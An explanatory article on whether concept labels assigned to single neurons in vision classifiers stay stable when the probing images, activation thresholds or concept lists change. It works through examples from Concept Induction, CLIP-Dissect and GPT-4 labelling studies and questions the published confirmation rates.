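# Are the concept labels given to single neurons in vision models stable? Evidence on test sets, thresholds and concept lists

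## How a neuron in a vision model gets a concept label

Neuron labelling is a set of techniques from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. A labelling method attaches a word or short phrase, such as "crosswalk", to one internal unit of an image classifier to describe what activates that unit. A classifier on its own outputs only a class, such as "street". If some units of a scene classifier reliably activated for crosswalks, cars or skyscrapers, an engineer could use them to see what the network had detected in a photograph before it produced that output.

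A neuron's label can look right but be wrong, which is a risk when people rely on it. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical chest X-ray model that predicts pneumonia and seems to rely on a neuron labelled "lung opacity". The neuron actually responds to markings specific to one hospital, so a clinician who believed the label would trust the prediction for the wrong reason.

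Every label also depends on which images researchers run through the network, how strong a response must be to count, and which words they allow as labels. Experiments can test whether a neuron keeps its label when one of these choices changes.

### From activations to a label

A vision network is a stack of layers, each made of many small computing units, or neurons. In a dense layer, a neuron is one node, which takes in the whole output of the previous layer. For each image, it produces a single number, called its activation. In a convolutional layer, a neuron is one channel. It applies a small filter at every position of its input and produces a grid of numbers, called an activation map, which shows where in the image the filter responded. Methods that need one number per image take the average or the maximum of this grid.

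Activation values have no natural unit. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, trained a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene and ran 1,370 images through it. The highest activation they recorded for the neuron they number 1 was 10.90. Whether an activation of 4 is strong for this neuron depends on the neuron's range. Researchers therefore set the activation threshold, the level above which a neuron counts as on, either as a share of the neuron's maximum or so that a chosen top percentage of its activations exceed it.

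Labelling begins with a probing set, the images on which the researchers record activations. Most methods then divide these images into a positive set, which excites the neuron, and a negative set, which does not. The researchers also need a concept set, the list of candidate labels, and some way of telling which probing images show each candidate. A score measures how closely the presence of a candidate matches the behaviour of the neuron across the images, and the candidate with the best score becomes the concept label. Yan and colleagues write this as a search for the maximum:

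label = the concept c in C with the highest sim(f, c; D)

Here f is the neuron, C the concept set, D the probing set and sim the score. The search always returns a label, because some candidate scores highest even if it fits badly. Changing C, D or sim can also change the label, even though f stays the same. When Yan and colleagues redrew the probing images at random, some neurons received different labels.

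Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compare labelling a neuron to training in reverse. Training starts with a concept, such as an image class, and searches for a network that matches it, while labelling starts with a neuron and searches for a matching concept. As in training, a search through thousands of candidates on a limited number of images can settle on one that fits those images by chance, so they recommend judging a label on a separate test set of images not used to choose it.

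### Three families of methods

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced Network Dissection, which labels a neuron by comparing the image regions where it responds most strongly with the outlines of known concepts. The method uses Broden, an image collection in which most concepts are outlined pixel by pixel, and checks each neuron against 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each image, it enlarges the neuron's coarse activation map to the size of the picture and marks the region where activation is in the neuron's top 0.5 per cent. It then scores each concept by intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the marked region and the concept's outline divided by their combined area, with both totals taken over the whole collection. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the label if its score exceeds 0.04.

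The method can only assign concepts that are in Broden, and its label may differ from the one a person would choose. Bau and colleagues show a neuron that their method labelled "crosswalk" and a human annotator labelled "horizontal lines". They also asked crowd workers whether the labels described the image patches that excited each neuron most. Among neurons that people could interpret, the workers accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer and 37 per cent in the first. They accepted 91 and 82 per cent of the labels written by humans for those layers.

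CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no annotated images. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, to rate how well each word in a concept set fits each probing image. It then looks for the word whose ratings best match the neuron's activations over the same images. The matching score that worked best in the paper's tests gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 for belonging to the images that excite the neuron, rather than applying a hard threshold. It also marks down words that fit most images. The default concept set is 20,000 common English words. Labels for neurons in the last layer of a classifier can be checked because each neuron stands for a known class. On 267 of these neurons, with the same images and concept set for both methods, CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58 per cent and Network Dissection for 44 per cent.

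In Concept Induction, Dalal and colleagues start from lists of the objects in each image. They use photographs from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, and link every listed object to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. A logical reasoning program, ECII, then uses this hierarchy to search for descriptions that hold for a positive set of images and fail for a negative set. A description may combine concepts, as in one neuron's label, "footboard, chain", which requires both objects in the image. If no description separates the two sets perfectly, ECII returns approximate ones with a score called coverage. For neuron 1, the positive set contained images with an activation of at least 8.72 (80 per cent of the maximum), and the negative set contained those with at most 2.18 (20 per cent). The best description was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994.

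### Coverage, worked through on ten images

Coverage is the share of images that a concept sorts correctly:

coverage = (positives that have the concept + negatives that lack it) / (all positives + all negatives)

Suppose a neuron has the activations below on ten images. Images 1 and 2 show a crosswalk, and images 1, 3, 4 and 5 show a car. We can divide the images using the 80/20 rule from the paper just described, or using a single cut at half the maximum activation, which the same group tried in an earlier paper, *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023).

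| Image | Activation | Crosswalk | Car | 80/20 rule | Cut at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | yes | yes | positive | positive |
| 2 | 9 | yes | no | positive | positive |
| 3 | 6 | no | yes | left out | positive |
| 4 | 5.5 | no | yes | left out | positive |
| 5 | 5 | no | yes | left out | positive |
| 6 and 7 | 1 | no | no | negative | negative |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | no | no | negative | negative |

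The 80/20 rule gives two positives and five negatives and leaves out the three images in the middle. Both positives show a crosswalk and none of the negatives do, so "crosswalk" scores 7/7. Only one positive and none of the negatives show a car, so "car" scores 6/7. The neuron therefore gets the label "crosswalk".

With a single cut at 50 per cent, images 3, 4 and 5 also count as positives. "Crosswalk" is now correct for two of the five positives and still correct for all five negatives, scoring 7/10. "Car" is correct for four of the positives and all the negatives, scoring 9/10, so the label changes to "car" even though the network, images and annotations are the same.

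The label also flips when IoU counts whole images instead of pixels, so the flip is not caused by how many pixels each concept covers. A threshold at 80 per cent of the maximum gives crosswalk 2/2 and car 1/5, while a threshold at 50 per cent gives crosswalk 2/5 and car 4/5. Both labels have some basis, since crosswalks accompany this neuron's strongest responses and cars its middling ones. The threshold determines which part of the range the label describes.

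Coverage has its own weakness with rare concepts. A concept that appears in none of the ten images, such as "giraffe", still scores 5/7 under the 80/20 rule, because all five negatives lack giraffes. With 20 positives and 980 negatives, it would score 0.98. This probably explains why Dalal and colleagues found coverage above 0.960 for every neuron that activated at all. Such a high score is weak evidence that the concept excites the neuron.

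A test by Oikarinen and colleagues supports this. They measured accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, which is identical to coverage when there is a single cut. They took concepts that matched a neuron well and randomly deleted half of each concept's labels, which should lower the score. Accuracy fell noticeably for only 24 per cent of neurons, but IoU fell noticeably for 94 per cent. They attribute the difference to the many images that neither show the concept nor excite the neuron, which largely determine accuracy but are left out of IoU.

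### Target and non-target activation rates

Two percentages measure how well a neuron's label fits new images. The target activation rate is the share of images with the labelled concept that activate the neuron. The non-target activation rate is the share of images without the concept that activate it. Both depend on the activation threshold. A useful label needs both a high target rate and a low non-target rate, because a neuron that activates on every image has a target rate of 100 per cent for any label.

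Dalal and colleagues measured the target and non-target activation rates with pictures from Google Images, using the labels as search terms. Of the 186 "cross_walk" pictures they ran through the network, 165 (88.7 per cent) activated neuron 1, as did 28.9 per cent of the pictures found under all the other labels. The group counts a label as confirmed when its target activation rate reaches 80 per cent, regardless of the non-target rate, so "cross_walk" was confirmed.

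Image search results don't always show the concept searched for. In the group's earlier paper, a search for "edifice" returned a watch model of that name, and the researchers did not filter the results. The opposite error is also possible, since a picture found under "road" may well contain a crosswalk and still count as a non-target image for "crosswalk".

Many papers describe these quantities with the information retrieval terms recall and precision, but they disagree about which is which. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, call the target activation rate recall. Oikarinen and colleagues call that rate precision, and use "recall" for the share of the images that excite the neuron that also show the concept. Yan and colleagues, the same three people as Oikarinen and colleagues, swap the terms back in a paper from the same year.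 Both usages are defensible, because the target rate is the neuron's recall if the neuron is treated as a detector for the concept, and the concept's precision if the concept is used to predict the neuron. But a reader who compares "recall" figures across papers may be comparing two different things. The two activation rates avoid this problem because their names describe what goes into them.

Among the images that turn a neuron on, the share that show the concept depends on both rates and on how common the concept is. With the rates for neuron 1, if half the images in a collection show a crosswalk, about 75 per cent of the images that turn the neuron on would show one. If only one image in a hundred shows a crosswalk, the figure would be about 3 per cent.

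### Wording, confirmation and score

A label can be called stable because its wording stays the same, because it remains confirmed, or because its score hardly changes. In practice, a label can be stable in one of these senses but not in another. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) labelled the neurons of one network with three methods: Concept Induction, CLIP-Dissect, and the language model GPT-4, which was given lists of the objects in positive and negative images and asked to name what distinguished the positive ones. Four of the neurons show the range of outcomes. Each label is followed by its target and non-target activation rates, in per cent.

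| Neuron | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross_walk (88.7 / 28.9) | restaurants (32.1 / 33.9) | Street Scene (92.1 / 29.9) |
| 3 | night_table (90.4 / 56.7) | dresser (95.3 / 66.2) | Bedroom (97.6 / 63.0) |
| 43 | central_reservation (95.5 / 85.0) | highways (100.0 / 61.9) | Outdoor Urban Scene (91.4 / 57.9) |
| 54 | skyscraper (98.7 / 70.4) | dining (13.7 / 62.9) | Home Interior (26.1 / 63.2) |

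Neurons 3 and 43 have three wordings each, and all six labels are confirmed. Most people would say that "night table", "dresser" and "bedroom" describe the same sort of picture. For neuron 54, the confirmed status changes with the wording. "Skyscraper" passes easily, while "dining" and "Home Interior" score lower on images of their own concept than on other images. Neuron 1 has two related labels that pass and one, "restaurants", that fails. The three methods differ in concept set, score and how they use the images, so the table doesn't show which difference changed a given label. Finding that out takes experiments that change one choice at a time.

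Different labels can get almost the same score for one neuron. Dalal and colleagues report that the runner-up for neuron 1, after two versions of "cross_walk", was "bushes, bush", with a coverage of 0.993 against 0.994, a difference of at most two or three of the 1,370 images. On new images, however, 88.7 per cent of the pictures found under the crosswalk label activated the neuron, against 48 per cent for the bushes label. Neuron 60 was labelled "paper_towels, jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 pictures found under that label activated it.

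The ten-image example also shows that confirming a label does not settle its wording. If new images behaved exactly like the old ones, then with the threshold at 50 per cent of the maximum, every crosswalk image and every car image would turn the neuron on. Both labels would have a target rate of 100 per cent and count as confirmed. Only the non-target rates would differ, at 3/8 for "crosswalk" and 1/6 for "car". With the threshold at 80 per cent, the target rate would stay at 100 per cent for "crosswalk" but fall to 25 per cent for "car".

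Label stability in the narrow sense is how often a neuron keeps the same label when one labeling choice changes and the network does not. Any figure for it depends on how strictly "the same" is defined. A count of exact matches treats a change from "night table" to "dresser" the same as a change from "crosswalk" to "restaurants". Oikarinen and Weng use a more lenient measure for a related task, comparing a proposed label with a known class name. They convert both phrases into vectors with a language model and compute the cosine similarity, which is higher for phrases with similar meanings. Neither measure tests whether a label is correct. If every probing image with lung opacity came from the hospital with the distinctive markings, the neuron in the X-ray example could keep its wrong label no matter how many times the sample was redrawn from that collection.

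## Three ways of dividing images into positive and negative sets

The cut at half the maximum activation, which changed the label from "crosswalk" to "car" in the ten-image example, comes from the earlier of the two 2023 papers by Dalal and colleagues. They compared three cuts in that paper, keeping the network, probing images and background knowledge the same. This was the first direct test of whether the cut matters in Concept Induction, and they concluded that it matters little.

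The group fine-tuned a ResNet50V2, a common convolutional network, on 6,187 photographs from ADE20K to recognise ten kinds of scene. Six are rooms, such as kitchens and bedrooms, and four are outdoor scenes. The network reached 87.50 per cent accuracy on validation images, the best of the six architectures they tried. They then ran 1,370 images through it and recorded the activations of the 64 neurons in the dense layer before the output. They analysed only the 29 neurons with an activation above zero on at least half of the images. This filter would exclude a neuron that responds to one rare thing.

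The neuron numbers below apply only to this network. The group trained it again for the later 2023 paper, so neuron 54 here is not the "skyscraper" neuron 54 of the previous section.

| Cut | Positive set | Negative set | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half/rest (Case I in the paper) | at least 50 per cent of the maximum | all other images | nothing |
| Half/zero (Case II) | at least 50 per cent of the maximum | activation exactly zero | everything in between |
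| Any/zero (Case III) | anything above zero | activation exactly zero | nothing |

Half/rest and half/zero have the same positive set, so a difference in their results comes from the negative set. Half/zero and any/zero have the same negative set, so a difference in their results comes from the positive set.

In the ten-image example, "car" beats "crosswalk" under all three cuts. Its coverage is 9/10 against 7/10 under half/rest, 7/8 against 5/8 under half/zero, and 7/10 against 5/10 under any/zero. "Crosswalk" wins only when the positive set is limited to images at or above 80 per cent of the maximum. None of the three cuts is that strict, so the experiment could not detect a label that depends on a neuron's very strongest responses.

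### The word lists for neuron 5

The group ran ECII, the program that searches for descriptions, once for each neuron and cut, or 87 times. From each run they kept the 50 descriptions with the highest coverage, split any pairs of concepts into separate words, and removed repeats. For neuron 5 under the half/rest cut, 25 of the 50 descriptions were single concepts and 25 were pairs, such as "flooring" together with "window", and these reduced to 15 words. A neuron's label in this experiment is therefore a list of words that doesn't show which concepts had to appear together.

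Neuron 5 is the only neuron whose lists the paper gives.

| Words | Half/rest | Half/zero | Any/zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| cabinet, ceiling, chair, floor, flooring, lamp, leg, painting, picture, table, windowpane | yes | yes | yes |
| arm, back | yes | yes | no |
| top, window | yes | no | no |
| wall | no | yes | yes |
| curtain, cushion, drapery, shade, table lamp | no | no | yes |
| Number of words | 15 | 14 | 17 |

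The overlap between two lists is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words across both. It is 13/16 (0.81) for half/rest and half/zero, 12/19 (0.63) for half/zero and any/zero, and 11/21 (0.52) for half/rest and any/zero. Near-synonyms explain little of the difference between the lists. Treating floor and flooring, painting and picture, window and windowpane, curtain and drapery, and lamp and table lamp as the same word raises the overlaps only to 0.85, 0.67 and 0.56.

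For this neuron, changing the negative set altered the list slightly, and changing the positive set altered it more. All three lists describe a furnished room. The two cuts at half the maximum add "arm" and "back", which are probably parts of chairs, since ADE20K annotates parts as well as whole objects. The any/zero cut adds curtains, cushions and lampshades. If these added words reflect the weaker responses, neuron 5 responds most strongly to chairs and tables and more weakly to soft furnishings, but one neuron is too little evidence to be confident.

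It is hard to know whether an overlap of 0.81 is high. Most of the scene classes are rooms, which usually have floors, ceilings and windows, so two different neurons that both prefer indoor scenes might have lists that overlap almost as much. The lists for the other 28 neurons would make it possible to check this. The paper ranks the descriptions only for half/rest, where "table" came first. "Table" appears in all three lists, but the paper does not show whether it would have remained neuron 5's one-word label under the other two cuts.

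### Checking the lists with Google images

To test the lists, the group searched Google Images for each word, took the first 200 results and removed duplicates by hand. This left at least 140 pictures per word and, by their estimate, 4,000 to 5,000 per neuron. They ran 80 per cent of the pictures through the network first and kept the other 20 per cent for a second evaluation. For each neuron and cutoff, they reported the share of pictures that activated the neuron.

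The paper does not define "activated" for these pictures. If any value above zero counted, neuron 54 would have been completely off for thousands of web pictures, even though it was on for at least half of the probing images. A threshold at half the maximum is more plausible, and the later paper gives that threshold for a related trial.

The reported share pools the images for all the words on a list. A neuron that responds to every table and to no ceiling would get a middling share, which would not show which word it responds to. Some of the words are also poor search terms. The group mentions that "base" returned images ranging from bed frames to military bases, and "arm", "back", "leg" and "top" probably returned people and clothing more often than furniture. The half/rest list for neuron 5 contains all four of these words, while the any/zero list contains only "leg".

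Under all three divisions, 11 of the 29 neurons were on for more than 90 per cent of their images, and 10 were on for less than 1 per cent. The other eight fell in between. Each cell in the table below gives the rate, in per cent, for the larger part of the images and then for the smaller part.

| Neuron | Half/rest | Half/zero | Any/zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.01 / 34.49 | 36.84 / 37.79 | 38.38 / 38.10 |
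| 7 | 6.31 / 0.14 | 7.48 / 0.19 | 5.71 / 0.20 |
| 22 | 37.32 / 35.13 | 26.00 / 23.06 | 26.24 / 25.62 |
| 34 | 56.46 / 56.74 | 56.46 / 56.74 | 57.58 / 58.17 |
| 35 | 16.32 / 14.29 | 16.31 / 17.62 | 9.25 / 9.55 |
| 55 | 53.81 / 55.37 | 47.88 / 46.27 | 38.36 / 35.39 |
| 56 | 4.16 / 4.82 | 4.06 / 4.32 | 2.22 / 2.17 |
| 58 | 1.80 / 1.33 | 1.80 / 1.33 | 1.68 / 1.40 |

The activation percentages differ only slightly from one cut to another, so the group concluded that the choice of cut has little effect on them.

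### Steady rates and steady labels

That conclusion is about percentages, and a steady percentage is weak evidence of a steady label. Neuron 4 was on for every picture under all three cuts, but this would happen with any list if the neuron is on for almost every photograph. Neuron 54 was on for none of the pictures in the larger part, and a neuron that is almost always off would score close to zero with any list. The rates for the 21 neurons at the two extremes could therefore have stayed the same even if their lists had changed completely.

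The January paper does not report how often neurons activate for non-target images, which would have shown which neurons activate for every image. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) later acknowledged that a high false-positive rate is a problem when using neuron labels to tell what a network has detected.

A neuron's rate can stay nearly the same when its label changes. Neuron 5's rate rose by only 3.4 percentage points between half/rest and any/zero, from 35.01% to 38.38%, although the two lists share just 11 of their 21 words. Pooling makes this more likely, because lists that share words also share pictures. The half/rest and half/zero lists, for example, have 13 words in common. If every word contributes the same number of pictures, and a given word always brings up the same ones, the rates for these two lists can't differ by more than about 13 points, even if the neuron is on for all the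 unshared pictures of one list and none of the other.

The reverse inference is safer, because if a word always retrieves the same pictures, a rate can change only if the list changed. Four of the eight middle neurons lost between 29 and 47 per cent of their highest rate when the cut changed. Neuron 22's rate dropped by 11 points when only the negative set changed, and then held steady. The rates of neurons 35 and 56 barely changed at that step, but fell by almost half when the positive set grew to include weak responses. Neuron 55's rate fell at both steps, by 15 points in total. "Slight" is a poor description of these differences, which occurred in half of the neurons whose rates had room to change.

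There is also some evidence of stability. Neurons 11, 12 and 29 each have the same rate, to two decimals, under all three divisions in both parts of the image set. Neuron 12 scored 95.20 per cent on the larger part and 94 per cent on the smaller each time. The most likely explanation is that ECII returned the same list under each division, but this is an inference from the rates, since the paper doesn't include the lists. Neurons 34 and 58 match in the same way between half/rest and half/zero, but not under any/zero.

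### The pictures held back for a second evaluation

Comparing the rates on the smaller and larger parts of the pictures shows how much they vary by chance. The copy of the paper on Dalal and colleagues' own site lists all 87 rates for the smaller part, and all but neuron 7's are within 3 percentage points of the rate on the larger part. The drops for neurons 22 and 55 are several times bigger than that and appear in both parts, so they are not sampling noise.

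The agreement between the two parts confirms that the rate for a given list is reproducible, but it does not make the labels more credible. Both parts come from the same searches for the same words, so if the search for "arm" mostly returned human arms, the "arm" images in both parts mostly show human arms.

Neuron 35 also shows why a match on one set of pictures can mislead. Its lists under half/rest and half/zero almost certainly differ, because its rates on the smaller part were 14.29 and 17.62. On the larger part, the rates were 16.32 and 16.31, close enough to suggest that the lists were the same.

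Under half/rest, neuron 7 went from 6.31 per cent on the larger part to 0.14 per cent on the smaller part, or about one picture in 700. The other two cuts show similar drops. If 6.31 per cent of a pool of pictures activate the neuron, a random sample of 700 should contain about 44 of them, so chance can't explain the gap. Either the two parts were not random samples of the same pictures, or there is an error in the figures. A single misprint is unlikely because the drop appears in all three cuts.

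Another pattern suggests the same thing. In the larger part, 14 rates across five neurons are exactly zero. In the smaller part, all 14 are between 0.12 and 0.22 per cent, even though a picture that activates one of these neurons should land in the larger part four times out of five. These differences are too small to affect the comparison of cuts, but they are a reason not to read much into rates near zero.

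### A fourth cut

In an appendix to their later 2023 paper, Dalal and colleagues reprinted the January rates, extended them to 54 neurons, and added a fourth cut, which counts images at 80 per cent of the maximum or more as positives and all others as negatives. The three original cuts lacked such a strict positive set. In the ten-image example, the fourth cut makes the label "crosswalk" again, with 10/10 against 6/10 for "car".

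The new rates follow the same pattern. Across all four cuts, 19 neurons stay above 80 per cent, 21 stay below 1 per cent, and 14 are in between. Among those 14, neuron 55's rate fell again, to 33.55 per cent under the strictest cut, 20 points below its half/rest rate. Neuron 5's rate rose to 45.17 per cent. The rate for neuron 14, which was not among the original 29, fell from 50.48 per cent under half/rest to 38.70 per cent under the new cut.

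The same appendix reports a trial of shorter lists, built from the best 10 or 20 descriptions instead of 50. At both lengths, neuron 4 still scored 100 per cent and neuron 54 zero. This fits the suspicion that the extreme rates depend on the neurons much more than on the words.

The group also warned readers to interpret these data very carefully, because they came from an incompletely trained network that classified poorly. This is hard to reconcile with the 87.50 per cent validation accuracy in the January paper, which reports identical rates for the neurons and cuts that both papers cover. If the later description is right, poor training may explain some of the all-or-nothing behaviour, and a better network might have been more sensitive to the cut.

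The small differences encouraged the group to adopt the 80/20 rule for their main study, although it was not one of the four cuts they compared. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) also uses this rule. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) instead builds the negative set from images with a nonzero activation of up to 20 per cent of the maximum, and discards images at exactly zero. Half/zero uses only the images at exactly zero, so for any neuron the two negative sets have no image in common.

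A more recent threshold test has a similar limitation, because its results are averages over neurons, which can stay level while some labels improve and others get worse. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a method that keeps a strongly activating image only if its activation is high enough relative to the neuron's median. The researchers varied the required ratio from 4 to 12 on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mean activation rate for neurons in the second-to-last layer stayed between 85.61 and 86.29 per cent, and two similarity scores for the last layer also barely changed. The researchers' explanation is that the most informative images survive at every setting, which is plausible, because the ratio only removes images that already rank among the strongest.

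## What the 80 per cent confirmation rule measures

The 80/20 rule determines which images Concept Induction draws a label from. In their main 2023 study, Dalal and colleagues tested the label on new images to check whether it was right. That procedure uses the figure of 80 per cent in four different ways.

| Step | What has to reach 80 per cent |
|---|---|
| Choosing the label | An image's activation, as a share of the neuron's maximum, for the image to join the positive set |
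| Dividing the new pictures | The share that goes into the confirmation step, with the rest kept for a statistical test |
| Counting the neuron as on | A new picture's activation, as a share of the neuron's maximum |
| Confirming the label | The share of the target pictures that turn the neuron on |

The published results do not fit this definition of "on", and the mismatch changes what a confirmed label means.

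### Neuron 1, step by step

Neuron 1, the "cross_walk" neuron from the first section, has a maximum activation of 10.90, so a new picture has to reach 8.72 to count as activating it. The group kept only JPEG files of at least 224 by 224 pixels from the Google Images results for a label, to match the ADE20K photographs. For a label with two parts, such as "footboard, chain", they required results for both words.

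The search for "cross_walk" produced 233 pictures, and the confirmation step used 186 of them. Dalal and colleagues write that the 165 pictures counted towards the label's 88.7 per cent target rate all activated neuron 1 at 8.72 or more.

Fourteen of the 64 neurons in the layer did not activate for any image. Of the other 50, 20 received a confirmed label. The group describes both cut-offs as "ad-hoc values that could both be chosen differently", and in 2024 Dalal and colleagues again called the 80 per cent "somewhat arbitrary". Their earlier trials, described in the previous section, varied the cut-offs for the positive and negative sets and the length of the word lists, but not the share of pictures needed to confirm a label.

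Chance can also affect whether a label passes the 80 per cent threshold. With about 110 pictures, sampling error can move a rate by seven or eight points in either direction, and some labels are closer to the threshold than that. "Teapot, saucepan" passed for neuron 30 at 81.5 per cent, and "skyscraper, river" failed for neuron 26 at 77.7 per cent.

### Rates that contradict the activations

The group kept 47 crosswalk pictures out of the confirmation step. They report that 43 of these (91.5 per cent) activated neuron 1 at 8.72 or more, and that the 47 pictures had a mean activation of 4.17 and a median of 4.13. These figures cannot all be right. If 43 pictures reach 8.72 and the other four score zero, the mean is

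(43 × 8.72 + 4 × 0) / 47 = 7.98

and any higher activation would only raise it. The median of 47 pictures is the 24th in order of activation, so it must also be at least 8.72. The non-target pictures have the same problem. If 28.9 per cent of them reached 8.72, their mean would be at least 2.52, but the printed mean is 0.67.

The numbers are consistent if "activated" means any activation above zero. The 43 crosswalk pictures that activated the neuron would then have a mean activation of 4.56, about 42 per cent of the neuron's maximum.

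The medians for the non-target pictures also suggest that the rates count every activation above zero. Activations in this layer seem never to go below zero, so the median is zero whenever fewer than half of the pictures activate the neuron. In the 2023 results, the non-target median is zero for all seven confirmed neurons with a non-target rate under 50 per cent, and above zero for all 13 with a higher rate. Neuron 30 has a rate of 49.93 per cent and a median of 0.00, while neuron 8 has a rate of 54.40 per cent and a median of 0.32. If the rates counted only activations above 80 per cent of the maximum, there would be no reason for the medians to change at a rate of 50 per cent.

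The 2024 comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 adds 35 confirmed labels, and 34 of them follow the pattern. The exception is GPT-4's label for neuron 22, which has a rate of 50.1 per cent and a median printed as zero. That zero could be a very small positive median after rounding.

The group's own later tables are the most direct evidence that rates reported for 80 per cent of the maximum were measured at activations above zero. In 2023 the group reported a target rate of 89.024 per cent and a non-target rate of 72.328 per cent for neuron 0, labelled "building", and gave the threshold as 80 per cent of the maximum. The 2024 error-margin paper by Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler gives the same two figures, to the third decimal, for activations above zero. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) gives both thresholds for these figures: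 80 per cent of the maximum in one table's caption, and above zero in a column heading of another. The second table also shows that only 2.276 per cent of the non-target pictures activated neuron 0 above 60 per cent of its maximum. The rate at 80 per cent cannot be higher than that, so 72.328 per cent appears to be the rate above zero.

The most likely explanation is that a label counted as confirmed when at least 80 per cent of its target pictures turned the neuron on at all, though the group has not said so. The 2024 paper and the 2026 article both drop the words "at least 8.72" from the account of neuron 1 but keep the 80 per cent threshold in their captions, without a correction or an explanation. Dalal and colleagues put their raw result files online in 2023, so a recount could probably settle the question.

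### How many labels would pass the rule as written

Under the rule as written, "cross_walk" would fail on the 47 held-out pictures. Their median was 4.13, so at least 24 of them were at or below that value, and at most 23, or 49 per cent, could have reached 8.72.

The group does not report the maximum activation of the other neurons, but the 2026 figures imply a lower limit for some. For neuron 0, 39.6 per cent of the non-target pictures exceeded 20 per cent of the maximum. Because this is fewer than half, the median non-target activation, 1.50, is at most 20 per cent of the maximum. The maximum is therefore at least 7.5, and the 80 per cent threshold is at least 6.0, while the median activation for "building" pictures was 2.00.

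The same argument rules out the labels of neurons 18, 19, 29, 36, 48, 49, 54 and 56. Neuron 48 is the most borderline of these, because 47.9 per cent of its non-target pictures exceeded 20 per cent of the maximum. Including neurons 0 and 1, ten of the 20 confirmed labels would fail. The argument does not show whether the other ten would. It combines shares from the confirmation pictures with medians from the held-out pictures, but the share of non-target pictures that turn each of these neurons on differs by no more than five percentage points between the two sets.

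The difference matters because the group chose each label from the neuron's strongest responses but seems to have confirmed it on responses of any strength. A typical crosswalk picture from the web activated neuron 1 at about 4.6, which is in the range between 2.18 and 8.72 that the 80/20 rule leaves out when choosing the label.

In the ten-image example, "car" fails when the threshold for "on" is 80 per cent of the maximum. When any activation above zero counts as "on", both "car" and "crosswalk" have a target rate of 100 per cent and pass. Their non-target rates are then 3/6 and 5/8, because the neuron is on for seven of the ten images.

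### The test on the held-out pictures

The group ran a Mann–Whitney test on the held-out pictures. The test ranks all the pictures by activation and checks whether the target pictures rank higher than chance would explain. It uses the activations themselves, so the confusion about the threshold does not affect it. Nineteen of the 20 confirmed labels passed at the 5 per cent level. The exception was "building" for neuron 0 (p = 0.0995).

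A label can pass the test whether the neuron responds much more strongly to target pictures than to non-target pictures or only slightly more. The test's z-score can be converted into the probability that a randomly chosen target picture activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen non-target picture, where 50 per cent means no difference. This probability is roughly 89 per cent for "cross_walk" on neuron 1 but only about 60 per cent for "slope" on neuron 18, and both labels passed. For "building", which failed, it is about 56 per cent. With nearly 700 non-target pictures for each label, even a modest difference can be statistically significant.

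The test therefore shows that most of the confirmed labels are related to their neurons, but not that the label is the best description or that the neuron is a usable detector for the concept.

### Runner-up labels

ECII returns a ranked list of descriptions, and in 2023 Dalal and colleagues applied the same procedure to the second and third entries. They confirmed 14 of the second-ranked labels and 13 of the third-ranked labels. Of the 20 neurons whose first label was confirmed, five had the same first and second label. For the other 15, the second label was confirmed in seven cases and failed in eight.

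Some of these pairs have the same coverage to three decimals, so the score gave almost no basis for choosing between the labels. The table shows how different the results could be in two cases, with each cell giving the label and its target rate.

| Neuron | Coverage of both labels | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.992 | open_fireplace, coffee_table (88.5 per cent) | open_fireplace, seat_base (43.3 per cent) |
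| 57 | 0.999 | shower_stall, screen_door (98.5 per cent) | cistern, screen_door (45.7 per cent) |

If ECII had ranked these pairs the other way round, neither neuron would have had a confirmed label. For other neurons, the first label failed but a lower-ranked one passed. For neuron 50, "night_table" failed at 65.6 per cent, but the second label, "pillow", reached 99.4 per cent. Neuron 62's first two labels were both "sideboard", at about 21 per cent, and its third, "buffet", reached 83.6 per cent. In total, 23 neurons had a confirmed label among their top three.

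Other neurons had confirmed labels that have little to do with each other. Neuron 54 passed with "skyscraper" at 98.7 per cent and with "hedgerow, hedge" at 91.2 per cent. Neuron 43 passed with "central_reservation" at 95.5 per cent and with "mountain" at 99.4 per cent. Both neurons turn on for most pictures of any kind. Neuron 43 was on for 85.0 per cent of the pictures found under labels other than "central_reservation", so a label picked at random would have a good chance of passing.

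### Concept Induction, CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 under the rule

In 2024, Dalal and colleagues applied the same confirmation rule to labels from CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 for the same network. CLIP-Dissect produced only 22 different labels for the 64 neurons. The researchers gave GPT-4 the object lists of all the positive images but of only one negative image per scene class, because the full negative set was too long for a prompt. They asked it for "classes of objects or general scenario", which invited broad answers.

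The table below shows how many neurons received a confirmed label from each method. It also shows how many would have received one if the threshold were 75 or 90 per cent, based on the published target rates. The last column gives the average non-target rate of the labels confirmed at 80 per cent.

| Method | Confirmed at 80 per cent | At 75 per cent | At 90 per cent | Different labels confirmed at 80 per cent | Average non-target rate |
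|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 24 | 12 | 19 | 56 per cent |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 54 per cent |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 27 | 20 | 14 | 49 per cent |

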